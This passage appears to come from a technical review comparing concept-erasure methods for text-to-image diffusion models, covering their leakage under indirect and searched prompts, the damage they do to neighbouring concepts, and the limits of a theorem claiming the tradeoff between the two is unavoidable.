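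Wang and colleagues found that inference-time methods vary widely in how narrowly they erase, depending on how broadly each one shifts the activations. They range from methods that erase the target concept strongly but heavily damage other concepts to methods that preserve other concepts well but let the target leak through. A developer can also narrow an erasure by replacing the target with a closely related concept, which caused less damage than an empty prompt in tests by Bui and colleagues.

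### Steering away from a concept or destroying it

Two edits that cover the same prompts can still change the model in different ways. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes avoidance from destruction. In avoidance, the word "horse" no longer steers the denoising toward horses, but the network could still generate one. Destruction leaves the word's steering in place but makes the network so unlikely to generate a horse that it produces something similar instead.

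The study tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten objects and three artists' styles. Gradient ascent reverses training so that the model gets worse at predicting noise in pictures of the target. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the target more often, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original model's weights. The study also included two versions of ESD, one that trains only the cross-attention layers (ESD-x) and one that trains the U-Net's weights more generally (ESD-u).

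Lu, Kriplani and colleagues looked for remaining knowledge of the target with four kinds of probe:

- searching for inputs that bring the target back
- giving the model visual context, such as an incomplete picture of the target
- varying the denoising process while leaving the prompt alone
- tracking what the model draws in place of the target as the erasure becomes stronger

The table shows how often a classifier recognized the target under its plain name and under one test of each of the first three kinds. The last column shows how often it recognized unrelated concepts that the erasure should have left intact.

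| Method | Plain name | Searched inputs | Visual context | Varied denoising | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
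| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 75.0% |

All seven methods appear to erase the concept when the prompt uses its plain name. They differ clearly on the probes, and the three most resistant methods are also the worst at preserving unrelated concepts.

The images that replaced an erased concept also support the distinction. As gradient ascent and Task Vector became stronger, these images settled on one consistent alternative. ESD instead produced varied images similar to those the model generates without a prompt, as expected from the basic objective.

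Avoidance leaves more leakage because it mainly changes how the model responds to certain text. If the erased concept is a horse, the layers that shape legs, manes and hooves still work, and a prompt mentioning a jockey, an incomplete picture or an unusual input can activate them. Destruction prevents more of this leakage by weakening those layers, but it can also degrade images of donkeys, which share many of the same shapes.

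The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues suggest only that more aggressive changes to the model may cause the heavier losses. The table shows losses on unrelated concepts, which suggests general damage as well as shared shapes. A model that has become worse at drawing everything will also score well on probes for the target, which may partly explain gradient ascent's success.

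The categories also overlap, and a low score on one probe is weak evidence that a concept is gone. With somewhat more visual context, the share of images showing the target rose from 3.2% to 21.2% for the model edited with STEREO, but only to 3.2% for gradient ascent. Task Vector resisted searched inputs well, but its edited model could still fill in a missing part of "Starry Night". Varying the denoising sometimes recovered a church that searched inputs had not.

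### When a conditional edit escapes the example

A gate is not linear, so the arithmetic of the three-dimensional example need not apply. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) make this the main argument for their method, Concept Pinpoint Eraser (CPE), in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*. Let $X$ be the matrix of word vectors for a prompt and $\Delta W$ the change to a cross-attention matrix. They first show that the change in the layer's output has an upper bound that grows with the size of $\Delta W X$. This size must be large for prompts about the target, to erase it, and small for all other prompts, to protect everything else.

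To estimate how small it can be, they assume that the word vectors of the other concepts form clusters with centers $\mu_r$ and shares $\pi_r$, and that each cluster spreads equally in all directions. The average size is then

$$\mathbb{E}\|\Delta W X\|_F^2=C\,\|\Delta W\|_F^2+\sum_r \pi_r\|\Delta W\mu_r\|_F^2$$

where $C$ is larger the more widely the clusters spread. An edit can reduce the second term to zero by leaving every center alone, much as SPEED does with its listed concepts. The first term remains, and it grows with the strength of the edit.

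The argument has two weaknesses. The formula gives an upper limit on the damage, so the actual damage can be small even when that limit is large. Its first term also depends on the assumption that clusters spread equally in all directions. If the vectors for donkeys vary along only a few directions, a linear edit can avoid those directions and leave the whole cluster unchanged. Lee and colleagues say only that linear edits may fail to preserve other concepts.

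CPE multiplies the change by a factor that depends on the prompt, so that $\Delta W X$ becomes $\Delta W X f(X)$. If $f$ were 1 for every prompt about the target and 0 for every other prompt, the edit would remove all three wordings for "horse" and leave "donkey" untouched. No linear edit can do that, because the vector for "donkey" is a combination of the vectors for those wordings.

Lee and colleagues call such a perfect gate infeasible and train an approximation, which must account for how the words in a prompt relate to each other. Erasing Bill Clinton, for example, should not affect Bill Murray, though both names contain "Bill". A small attention layer compares the words and assigns each one a gate value between 0 and 1. During training, one loss term redirects the target to a substitute, and another keeps the added change close to zero for similar concepts. Training also adds noise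 to these concepts and mixes them at random to keep the gate from overfitting to the list.

Lee and colleagues write that the gate's nonlinearity may hinder broad erasure when the gate has been trained on only a few examples of the target. They therefore train it in rounds against inputs that still produce the target, as Receler and STEREO do. The developer again has to decide how much to cover, this time by choosing which prompts should open the gate.

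A gate can avoid the limitation in the linear example if the text vectors contain enough information to separate requests for the target from requests for its neighbors, and if training covers enough of both. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, CPE balanced the two aims better than most methods but still had to trade one against the other. A practical drawback is that users can remove a gate, as they could the old safety filter, but not a linear edit that the developer has merged into $W$.

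CPE's gate also depends only on the text, so it cannot distinguish between images generated from the same prompt. For example, "a farm animal in a field" may produce a horse or a donkey, depending on the starting noise, but the gate has to open for both or for neither. A component that took the unfinished image as input could distinguish them. GRACE comes closer to this because its added layers respond to features of the target. But it can only react once the animal has begun to take shape, and at that stage a horse and a donkey may still look much alike.

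## What robustness costs in neighboring concepts

To learn how much specificity a developer gives up for generality, researchers have to measure both in the same edited models. Wang and colleagues did this for thirteen methods in September 2026. They used each method to erase dog, bear, horse, cat and castle from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. They then generated around 200 images for each kind of prompt and used CLIP to assign each image one of 65 labels.

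### The measures

- Unlearning accuracy measures efficacy. It is the share of pictures from prompts naming the target that CLIP labels as something else.
- The indirect recovery rate measures leakage. It is the share of pictures from indirect prompts that CLIP labels as the target. The prompts use words that often accompany the target in image captions, such as "moat" and "drawbridge" for a castle.
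- Neighbor preservation compares CLIP's accuracy on neighbors after the edit with its accuracy before.
- Control preservation is the same comparison for three unrelated concepts, such as a cactus or a melon.
- The damage gap is control preservation minus neighbor preservation. A large gap means that the edit harms neighbors in particular. A small gap can mean little harm, or equal harm to everything.

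For a set $N$ of neighbors, with accuracy $A(n)$ before the edit and $A'(n)$ after it, neighbor preservation is

$$\mathrm{NP}=\frac{100}{|N|}\sum_{n\in N}\frac{A'(n)}{A(n)}$$

A neighbor that CLIP recognizes in half of the pictures before the edit and in a quarter afterward therefore contributes a score of 50.

Most of the thirteen methods have come up already. Of the others, SalUn retrains only the weights that respond most strongly to the target, and TRUST does the same with individual neurons. EDiff balances erasure against retention during training. SAFREE shifts the prompt's vectors away from the target while the model runs. SLD (Safe Latent Diffusion) is used here at its strongest preset. The table gives averages over the five targets, except for SAeUron, whose averages exclude the castle.

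| Method | Unlearning accuracy | Indirect recovery rate | Neighbor preservation | Control preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 58.7 | 100 | 100 |
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 20.9 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | – | 76.4 | 98.0 |
| EDiff | 79.4 | 17.4 | 73.4 | 95.8 |
| CPE | 99.6 | – | 71.9 | 99.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
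| SAFREE | 91.4 | 8.4 | 64.7 | 85.7 |
| SAeUron | 78.4 | 27.6 | 59.0 | 89.2 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 | 89.1 |
| SalUn | 93.7 | 12.8 | 58.4 | 90.2 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| STEREO | 98.5 | 3.5 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

Wang and colleagues report an average unlearning accuracy of 99.8 for STEREO, but their results for the five targets average 98.5, which is the figure in the table.

No method has an unlearning accuracy above 90 and a neighbor preservation above 80. STEREO leaks little but preserves only 18.0% of the model's ability to draw neighbors, while SEOT preserves 85.1% but leaks far more. The two thresholds are round numbers, and TRUST would pass if the one for preservation were 75. But the three methods that preserve neighbors best all erase weakly, with unlearning accuracies of 81 to 83. As one would expect, the damage is concentrated in neighboring concepts, since every method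 except STEREO keeps at least 85% of its accuracy on controls.

### How much of the loss robustness requires

Robustness alone does not explain the loss, because equally robust methods lose different amounts. AdvUnlearn and STEREO have the same unlearning accuracy, yet AdvUnlearn preserves 71.5% and STEREO 18.0%. AdvUnlearn leaks somewhat more, so that comparison is not quite fair, but SLD leaks less than either (0.5%) and still preserves 58.8%. STEREO loses 82 points where SLD loses 41, so about half of STEREO's loss must come from its design rather than from blocking these indirect prompts. Users can switch SLD off, but RECE, which changes the model's weights, does nearly as well, with 3.0% leakage and 56.1% preservation.

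Eleven of the methods have a leakage figure in the table. For seven of them, another method is better on both leakage and neighbors. SLD beats RECE and STEREO, and UCE beats ESD, SalUn, EDiff, SEOT and SAeUron. Four methods remain:

| Method | Leakage | Neighbors preserved |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SAFREE | 8.4% | 64.7% |
| SLD | 0.5% | 58.8% |

Even among these methods, those with lower leakage preserve fewer neighboring concepts. SLD's leakage is ten points lower than UCE's, but its neighbor preservation is 30 points lower.

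UCE ranks first on average, but it is not robust for every target. Its leakage across the five targets averages 10.5%, with a standard deviation of 23.4, which is almost the largest possible for that average. Nearly all of the leakage must therefore come from one target, which appears in about half of the pictures generated from its indirect prompts.

Wang and colleagues also report a broader measure, the share of all neighbor and control pictures that CLIP labels correctly. It includes animals and buildings that were considered as neighbors but did not qualify. The unedited model scores 70.5%, RECE 43.3%, SLD 35.0% and STEREO 19.7%. On this measure SLD no longer beats RECE, but both still beat STEREO.

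STEREO is still worth considering because it was designed to withstand prompts that a program searches for, while these indirect prompts are ordinary English. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues found STEREO far more resistant than RECE to searched inputs. Part of the extra loss may result from protection that Wang and colleagues did not measure.

### Differences between targets

The averages combine very different cases. Each cell below gives leakage first and neighbor preservation second.

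| Target | Leakage before editing | SEOT | AdvUnlearn | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 27.0 | 30.0, 84.2 | 20.0, 63.1 | 1.0, 1.8 |
| Bear | 85.5 | 13.5, 64.1 | 1.0, 67.4 | 2.0, 13.8 |
| Horse | 75.5 | 38.5, 97.1 | 23.0, 71.4 | 7.5, 14.7 |
| Cat | 96.0 | 34.0, 82.0 | 0.0, 72.4 | 7.0, 27.6 |
| Castle | 9.5 | 6.5, 98.2 | 1.0, 83.1 | 0.0, 32.0 |

AdvUnlearn's average leakage of 9% comes almost entirely from dogs and horses. When it erases cats, it removes all leakage and preserves 72.4% of the neighbors, so robustness to indirect prompts requires losing at most 28 points for that target. For bears the upper bound is about 33 points. STEREO loses 72 and 86 points on the same two targets without leaking less. AdvUnlearn preserves less by the broader count, which falls from 85.5% to 50.8% after it erases "cat", but STEREO's falls further, to 27.7%.

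With SEOT, the model still draws as many dogs as the unedited model, so SEOT's good preservation of their neighbors came with no robustness. SAeUron preserves only 4.3% of dogs' neighbors, compared with 64% to 86% for the other three animals, and this one result lowers its average to SLD's level. STEREO keeps only 27% of its accuracy on controls when it erases horses, so its result there includes a lot of general damage.

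On castle, the easy case, SEOT and AdvUnlearn both exceed 90 on unlearning accuracy and 80 on neighbor preservation. Other methods may too, since Wang and colleagues publish separate results for only seven of the thirteen. Given CPE's average and spread, its unlearning accuracy must be at least about 98 for every target, and its neighbor preservation varies so much that it very probably exceeds 80 for at least one.

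All five neighbors of "dog" are subtypes of it, so STEREO's 1.8% may be what some developers want. "Cat" is a cleaner test because four of its five neighbors are wild cats, such as lynxes and tigers.

The labels cause a related problem. "Labrador" and "retriever" are among the 65 labels, so if an indirect prompt for a dog produces a labrador and CLIP labels it correctly, the picture does not count as leakage. This may be why the unedited model appears to draw a dog for only 27% of these prompts. When Wang and colleagues checked CLIP on 500 pictures, it recognized 97% of them, but it only had to distinguish the five targets. Measuring neighbor preservation requires harder distinctions, such as telling a donkey from a mule.

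Wang and colleagues erased five more targets (snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car) with four of the methods to see whether the pattern extends beyond the first set. STEREO again erased nearly everything and preserved only 16% to 27% of the neighbors. ESD passed both thresholds for snakes, at 97.9 and 81.3, but the neighbors of "snake" are again all subtypes, such as cobras and pythons.

SalUn's results seem to be the best in this second group, but they are weak evidence that a method can be robust with little damage to neighboring concepts, because its measurements conflict. For four of the five targets, it has no leakage and preserves 63% to 73% of the neighbors. In its broader count, however, CLIP labeled only 0.9% of the neighbor and control pictures correctly after SalUn erased "butterfly", down from 36.0%. The model can hardly have preserved 73% of the neighbors and 94% of the controls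 at the same time.

### SDXL and FLUX

Wang and colleagues also tested two newer generators, SDXL and FLUX, but only with ESD and three targets.

| Generator and target | Unlearning accuracy | Neighbor preservation |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL, cat | 99 | 90.9 |
| SDXL, castle | 91 | 85.0 |
| SDXL, dog | 77 | 77.1 |
| FLUX, cat | 83 | 37.8 |
| FLUX, castle | 85 | 40.5 |
| FLUX, dog | 78 | 35.6 |

On SDXL, ESD passes both thresholds for two of the three targets, whereas no method passed both on average with the old model. Wang and colleagues do not report leakage measurements for SDXL, so these edits may still be easy to get around with indirect prompts.

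ESD does far more harm to neighbors on FLUX than on SDXL, and it erases cats and castles less thoroughly. Control preservation stays between 95% and 99%, so the damage is again specific to neighbors. Leakage is 8.5% for dogs, 9.5% for cats and 20.0% for castles. The comparison between generators is rough because Wang and colleagues used different layers, learning rates and numbers of training steps when adapting ESD to each one. The tests also include no method designed to be robust, so they can't show whether AdvUnlearn's advantage over STEREO would hold on a newer generator.

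### People, styles and searched prompts

All of these targets are objects. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, published in October 2026, extends the evidence to celebrities, artists' styles, protected characters and products, and nudity. It introduces a method, Push-Pull for short, that limits how far an edit may go. For a target vector $c_e$, such as "Barack Obama", and a more general one $c_g$, such as "person", the training penalizes

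$$\max\left(\cos(W'c_e,Wc_e)-m_{\text{push}},\,0\right)+\max\left(m_{\text{pull}}-\frac{\cos(W'c_e,Wc_g)}{\cos(Wc_e,Wc_g)},\,0\right)$$

where $W$ is the original key or value matrix and $W'$ the edited one. The first term pushes the target away from its old key or value until their cosine falls to $m_{\text{push}}$, then stops. The second keeps at least a share $m_{\text{pull}}$, set to 40%, of the target's original similarity to "person". Further terms protect the general concept and the model's ability to remove noise. A developer can lower $m_{\text{push}}$ to erase more, and the method then moves along its own tradeoff between erasing and preserving.

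The neighbor test is demanding because it uses 50 other celebrities or 50 other styles that none of the methods had access to during editing. CMMD, an alternative to FID, measures preservation by comparing the edited model's images with the original model's. Push-Pull has the best combinations of erasure and preservation for celebrities, styles and characters, while STEREO and DUO preserve less.

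The robustness figures come from a different target, nudity. Two automated searches for inputs that restore it had the following success rates:

| Method | First search | Second search | CMMD on everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 92% | 79% | 4.1 |
| ESD | 92% | 69% | 13.9 |
| Push-Pull | 83% | 20% | 1.4 |
| DUO | 47% | 1% | 6.4 |
| STEREO | 8% | 4% | 139.5 |

STEREO fits the pattern of high robustness and heavy loss. DUO fits it less well, because it is much more robust than ESD but changes everyday pictures less than half as much. Nudity had no standard set of neighbors, so the last column covers only everyday captions. The study therefore never measures both robustness to searched inputs and damage to neighbors on the same target. Its conclusion about how the two relate combines results for nudity with results for celebrities and styles.

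The ESD results left open whether the damage on FLUX came from ESD or from the generator. In a small test on FLUX with Barack Obama, Van Gogh and Mickey Mouse as targets, ESD and Push-Pull erased almost equally well, with 0% and 1% of pictures still recognized, respectively. But CMMD was 1,512 for ESD and 240 for Push-Pull, so much of the damage may come from ESD.

### Two claims to gain on both sides

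Two other studies from 2026 present methods meant to improve robustness and preservation together. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AEGIS* that most edits target a single word on the edge of a concept and so leave the rest intact. They search for a vector near the middle of the concept and steer the model away from it.

To limit the damage, AEGIS keeps the weights $\theta$ close to their original values $\theta_0$. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erasure loss and $g_r=\theta-\theta_0$ the change to the weights so far. If a training step would move the weights further from $\theta_0$, AEGIS replaces $g_e$ with

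$$\hat g=g_e-\omega\,\frac{\langle g_e,g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

When $\omega=1$, the step is at right angles to the change already made, so the distance from the original weights stays the same to a first approximation. $\omega$ starts near zero so that the early steps can focus on erasing. The rule doesn't require a list of concepts to preserve, but this also means it uses no information about donkeys and treats every change to the weights alike, whichever concepts depend on them.

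Three automated searches restored nudity in 12%, 8% and 4% of cases after erasure with AEGIS, compared with 46%, 14% and 7% after STEREO. AEGIS also had a better FID, at 17.4 against 18.3. When the erased concept was "church", AEGIS was again better than STEREO on both robustness and FID, but its FID of 19.1 was worse than that of several less robust methods, which scored about 17.4. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the same searches restored nudity in 36%, 27% and 13% of cases, so AEGIS's protection depends on the generator. Li, Li and colleagues define retention as the survival of unrelated concepts, and their main results measure preservation only with FID and CLIP score. These results show gains in robustness and general quality, but not how much AEGIS damages neighboring concepts.

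Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, pay more attention to neighbors. Their method, PARSE, works in four steps:

1. For every entry in the text encoder's vocabulary, it records how a prompt with that entry changes the predicted noise.
2. It puts entries on the erase list if they change the noise much as the target does and CLIP finds the target in their pictures. All others go on the retain list.
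3. It takes the directions of the erase list, subtracts whatever they share with the retain list, and removes the remainder from the cross-attention values.
4. It searches for inputs that still restore the target and extends the erasure to them if enough of their direction lies outside the retained space.

The third step resembles SPEED's restriction to the null space and has the same difficulty with long lists. The retain list has about 40,000 entries on average, so PARSE presumably protects only their main directions.

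PARSE matches or beats STEREO in every search reported for nudity, Van Gogh and "garbage truck". One search restored Van Gogh's style in 6% of cases after PARSE and 17% after STEREO. On everyday captions, PARSE's FID is 14.2 to 14.4, almost the same as the unedited model's 14.2, while STEREO's is 16.3 to 16.7.

The evidence on neighboring concepts is thinner. Sample pictures show that the model can still generate a tow truck after "garbage truck" is erased, and a street scene in another artist's style after Van Gogh is erased. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur also measured preservation on the retain lists of five targets, where PARSE preserved more than competing methods. But an average over 40,000 vocabulary entries can hide heavy damage to a few kinds of truck, and PARSE itself selected those entries to protect.

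The three studies disagree about the older methods too. One of the automated searches appears in all of them, with nudity as the target. Its success rates were as follows:

| Method | In the Push-Pull tests | In the AEGIS tests | In the PARSE tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 92% | 80% | 71% |
| ESD | 92% | 73% | 44% |
| RECE | – | 73% | 54% |
| AdvUnlearn | – | 65% | 5% |
| STEREO | 8% | 14% | 5% |
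| The study's own method | 83% | 8% | 5% |

STEREO is robust in all three, but AdvUnlearn is either one of the weaker methods or as good as the best, depending on the study. Li, Li and colleagues applied every older method to the denoising network, which may explain part of the difference if the other study used a version that edits the text encoder. The disagreement matters because AdvUnlearn is the main evidence that a method can resist indirect prompts and still preserve about 70% of neighboring concepts. If a search restores the target in 65% of cases, that result does not extend to erasure that also resists a search.

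## Is the tradeoff unavoidable? The argument from overlapping representations

STEREO destroys far more neighboring concepts than AdvUnlearn, so much of the loss depends on the method. Some loss might still be unavoidable, and Wang and colleagues claim to prove that it is. They argue that a generator represents horses and donkeys in partly the same way, so nobody can reliably remove horses without disturbing donkeys. Their proof has three short steps, and most of its difficulties are in the premises.

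### The quantities in the theorem

Suppose the generator has received a prompt $p$ and reached step 25 of 50. One cross-attention layer in the middle of the U-Net produces a vector for every position in the image. The average of these vectors, $\Phi_\theta(p)$, is the prompt's activation. The theorem uses five further quantities:

- The activation region of a concept contains the activations of all prompts whose pictures show that concept. The region for "horse" therefore includes some prompts about jockeys.
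- The overlap coefficient $\kappa$ is a share of the target's region. Wang and colleagues first widen every region to include all points within a radius $\rho$. Then $\kappa$ is the fraction of the target's widened region, by volume, that also lies in the widened region of some other concept.
- The leakage bound $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability, over all possible prompts, that the edited model draws the target.
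- The displacement of a prompt is the distance between its activations before and after the edit, and $\gamma$ is an upper limit on the average displacement of non-target prompts. In this average, every concept other than the target has equal weight.
- The Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how quickly pictures change with activations. If two activations are a distance $d$ apart, the probabilities that their pictures show a given concept differ by at most $Ld$. This has to hold both between two prompts and between the original and the edited model.

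### Three steps to the bound

1. Take a prompt that produces a horse. The proof sets the probability of a horse at 1 before the edit, and a robust erasure lowers it to $\varepsilon$ or less. Since the probability can fall by at most $L$ times the displacement, the activation must move by at least $\Delta=(1-\varepsilon)/L$.
2. Some prompts for other concepts have activations in the overlap with the horse region. The proof assumes that the edit displaces these by at least $\Delta$ too, and that they make up at least a share $\kappa$ of all non-target prompts. The average displacement is then at least $\kappa\Delta$.
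3. Inserting $\Delta$ from the first step gives

$$\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

To estimate $L$, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of prompts that differed in a synonym, the scene or the main concept. In the unedited model, the probability of the concept never changed by more than 0.174 per unit of distance. With $L=0.174$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, every horse prompt must move by at least $0.95/0.174=5.46$. The average displacement over all other concepts must then be at least $0.81\times5.46=4.42$ for "horse" and $0.27\times5.46=1.47$ for "castle". If $\kappa$ is above zero, no edit can have both zero leakage and zero displacement.

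These numbers are illustrative. Other prompts might reveal a larger $L$, which would lower the bound. The proof also needs $L$ to hold between the original and edited models, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they estimated it only for variations of the prompt.

### Estimating the overlap

Nobody can compute the volume of such regions directly, so Wang and colleagues use samples. For each concept, they fill 50 prompt templates with its name and record the activations. They set the radius to the median distance between pairs of the target's activations. The estimate of $\kappa$ is the share of the target's activations that have a neighbor's activation within that radius. This method gives the 81% overlap for "horse", as well as 89% for "dog", 82% for "bear", 77% for "cat" and 27% for "castle".

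The values depend on the layer and step at which they are measured. Across six layers, the estimate for "castle" ranges from 0.00 to 0.39, and at one layer it is higher than the estimate for "cat". At step 10 instead of step 25, it is 0.77. Wang and colleagues therefore rely only on the ranking of the targets, which is fairly stable (rank correlations of at least 0.80 with the main layer). The ranking among the animals is still uncertain, because with 50 samples a share near 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.06, larger than the gap between "cat" and "bear".

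### Does the loss grow with the overlap?

The table compares displacement and neighbor preservation for an edit that leaks and one that leaks little. Wang and colleagues measured these displacements at a later layer and without averaging over the image, so they are much larger than 4.42 and not comparable with it.

| Target | $\kappa$ | ESD, displacement of neighbors | ESD, neighbors preserved | STEREO, displacement of neighbors | STEREO, neighbors preserved |
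|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 128.4 | 83.0% | 75.9 | 32.0% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 194.8 | 87.4% | 234.2 | 27.6% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 213.6 | 81.1% | 233.4 | 14.7% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 221.0 | 58.0% | 240.9 | 13.8% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 235.4 | 93.5% | 257.0 | 1.8% |

STEREO and AdvUnlearn generally move neighbors further when $\kappa$ is higher, and both preserve fewer of them at each step down the table. ESD preserves the neighbors of "dog" best, although "dog" has the highest overlap. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which limits only robust edits.

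Four of these five targets are animals with nearly the same $\kappa$, so the pattern might mostly reflect a difference between animals and castles. Wang and colleagues therefore added snake (0.37), fish (0.52), tree (0.63), butterfly (0.66) and car (0.83). Averaged over four methods, neighbor preservation falls with each increase in $\kappa$, but only from 65.0% to 58.8% overall. The averages may understate the relation, because some edits hardly erased the harder targets. ESD's unlearning accuracy was 97.9 for snakes but only 39.7 for trees.

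Pooling all ten targets gives clearer evidence. The rank correlation between $\kappa$ and neighbor preservation is about −0.81 for STEREO and −0.15 for ESD. The STEREO correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, though the neighbors of the added targets are mostly subtypes, such as pythons and sedans.

Wang and colleagues suggest estimating $\kappa$ before an edit to predict which targets a developer can erase cleanly. In their results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, only "castle" and "snake", the two targets with the lowest overlap, reach both an unlearning accuracy above 90 and a neighbor preservation above 80. On SDXL, however, ESD passed both thresholds for "cat" at a $\kappa$ of 0.65 and for "castle" at 0.72, so a developer would have to find a new cutoff for each generator. The estimate fails on FLUX, where it is near 1 even for an airplane and a teapot.

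### A share of the target or a share of the neighbors

The second step of the proof requires the share of non-target prompts that fall in the overlap, but $\kappa$ is a share of the target's region. The two can be very different, just as a village can lie entirely inside a county while almost none of the county's residents live there.

Wang and colleagues explicitly assume the link between the two. They say it holds if the prompts for each concept spread evenly over its region, but an even spread isn't enough. Their vocabulary has 64 concepts besides "horse", each with equal weight, so the seven neighbors supply only $7/64$, or 11%, of the non-target prompts. By their account, the other concepts contribute almost nothing to the overlap. Even if every neighbor prompt fell inside the overlap, the bound for "horse" would drop from 4.42 to 0.60, and each unrelated concept added to the vocabulary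 would lower it further.

The available measurements don't show whether the original bound holds. After STEREO erased "horse", the activations of ponies, donkeys and deer moved by about 9.0 on average, and those of castles and cars by 2.1. The bound of about 4.4 lies between these two averages, and Wang and colleagues don't report the average over all 64 concepts.

The obvious repair is to average over neighbors only, as neighbor preservation already does. If $\kappa_N$ is the share of neighbor prompts that fall in the target's region, and the rest of the proof holds, then

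$$\gamma_N\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa_N\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

where $\gamma_N$ limits the average displacement of neighbors. The published figures show how much of the horse region each neighbor covers: 78% for mares, 72% for ponies, 66% for stallions, 41% for donkeys, 38% for foals, 30% for zebras and 22% for mules. If all regions are equally large and prompts spread evenly over them, the same percentages of the neighbors' prompts fall in the horse region. Their average is 50%, which gives a bound of 2.7. Each neighbor of "castle" covers only 5% to 12% of its region, for a bound between 0.3 and 0.7. A theorem about neighbors could therefore survive this objection, and the contrast between horses and castles would even grow.

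### Close to a horse without being one

The first step applies only to prompts that produce a horse. A prompt that always produces a donkey lies outside the original horse region and enters the overlap only because of the widening. The proof assigns it the same minimum displacement "by continuity". This is the most serious gap, because the theorem's assumptions suggest the opposite.

Consider a prompt whose activation lies at a distance $r$ from that of a horse prompt. Its probability of producing a horse may already be lower by $Lr$, so the edit has less to remove. The same reasoning as in the first step then yields a smaller minimum:

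$$\text{displacement}\;\ge\;\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}-r$$

If the donkey prompt never produces a horse, its probability of producing one differs from the horse prompt's by 1, so the two activations must be at least $1/L$ apart. With the measured $L$, this distance is 5.75, more than the 5.46 that the edit must move horse prompts. The right-hand side is then negative, so the formula doesn't require the donkey prompt to move. The same is true for any $L$ and $\varepsilon$, because $1/L$ is never smaller than $(1-\varepsilon)/L$.

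The best reply is that real edits change weights that many prompts share, rather than moving single points. A change that moves horse prompts far while leaving nearby donkey prompts in place would have to be very sharp. Measurements by Wang and colleagues support this reply. In all six methods they checked on "horse", neighbors moved further than controls. With TRUST, the average movement was 15.8 for horses, 8.8 for neighbors and 3.1 for controls. With STEREO, neighbors moved even further than horses. However, this evidence covers only edits that people have tried, and an impossibility result would also have to cover untried ones.

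### A displaced donkey may still be a donkey

Even a correct lower bound on $\gamma$ would not prove that the model loses anything. $L$ sets only a maximum change in the picture for a given displacement, so a displacement of 4.42 could lower the probability of a donkey by anywhere from 0 to 77 percentage points. Proving a loss would require a minimum change in the picture for a given displacement.

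As the table above shows, displacement alone is a poor predictor of damage to neighboring concepts. When the target is "dog", STEREO moves neighbors only 9% further than ESD does, but preserves 1.8% of them, compared with 93.5% for ESD. When the target is "castle", STEREO moves neighbors less than ESD does but still damages them far more. The direction of the movement presumably matters more than its length.

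Wang and colleagues treat neighbor preservation as a stand-in for $\gamma$. This can be reasonable for a single method; STEREO's displacement and damage, for example, rise together across the targets. They also point out that one value of $L$, around 0.0034, fits STEREO's displacements on all five targets to within 8%, and infer that STEREO operates close to the theoretical minimum. AdvUnlearn is a counterexample, since it removed all leakage for "cat" while moving the neighbors by 110.5, less than half of STEREO's 234.2. STEREO can be near the minimum for "cat" only if each edit has its own $L$, and in that case the bound gives little information about what a different edit could achieve.

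### One layer is not the whole network

Two prompts can have similar average activations at one layer and still lead to different pictures. The unedited model draws a horse for "horse" and a donkey for "donkey", so it has the information to distinguish them somewhere. In SDXL's text encoder, horses, ponies and donkeys all have an estimated overlap of 1.0 within a set of ten concepts. The denoising network then separates them, and ponies and donkeys have an overlap of zero there in the same test.

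Wang and colleagues accept that one layer doesn't determine the image, and they treat $L$ as a constant of the full network that includes the effects of other layers. This makes the premise easier to satisfy, but it may also make $L$ so large that the bound is uninformative. They excluded SEOT from their displacement measurements because its effect was not measurable at the later layer, yet its unlearning accuracy for "castle" is 98. If erasure can succeed with almost no displacement at a layer, the bound at that layer must be close to zero.

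The theorem assumes an oracle that can tell whether a picture shows a horse. In the extreme case, a developer with such an oracle could let the original model finish every picture and replace only those with a horse by a blank image. This would remove every horse without changing any donkey or any activation inside the network. The theorem rules this out by assuming that every successful erasure shifts the target's activations.

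In practice there is no perfect oracle, and anyone with the weights could remove the check. The tradeoff may well be real for edits that a developer can publish in the weights themselves. But it would then come from the difficulty of building the distinction into the network, and nobody has shown that a network couldn't learn to imitate the filtered generator. Separability doesn't automatically solve the problem either. The estimated overlap in FLUX's text encoder is zero for all five targets, yet ESD reduced FLUX's accuracy on the neighbors of "dog", "cat" and "castle" by more than half. Those were the only targets that Wang and colleagues erased from FLUX.

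### When the neighbor is a kind of horse

A mare is a horse, so no edit can remove every horse and keep the mares, however the model represents them. This conflict, which follows from the definitions, explains part of the high overlap for "horse".

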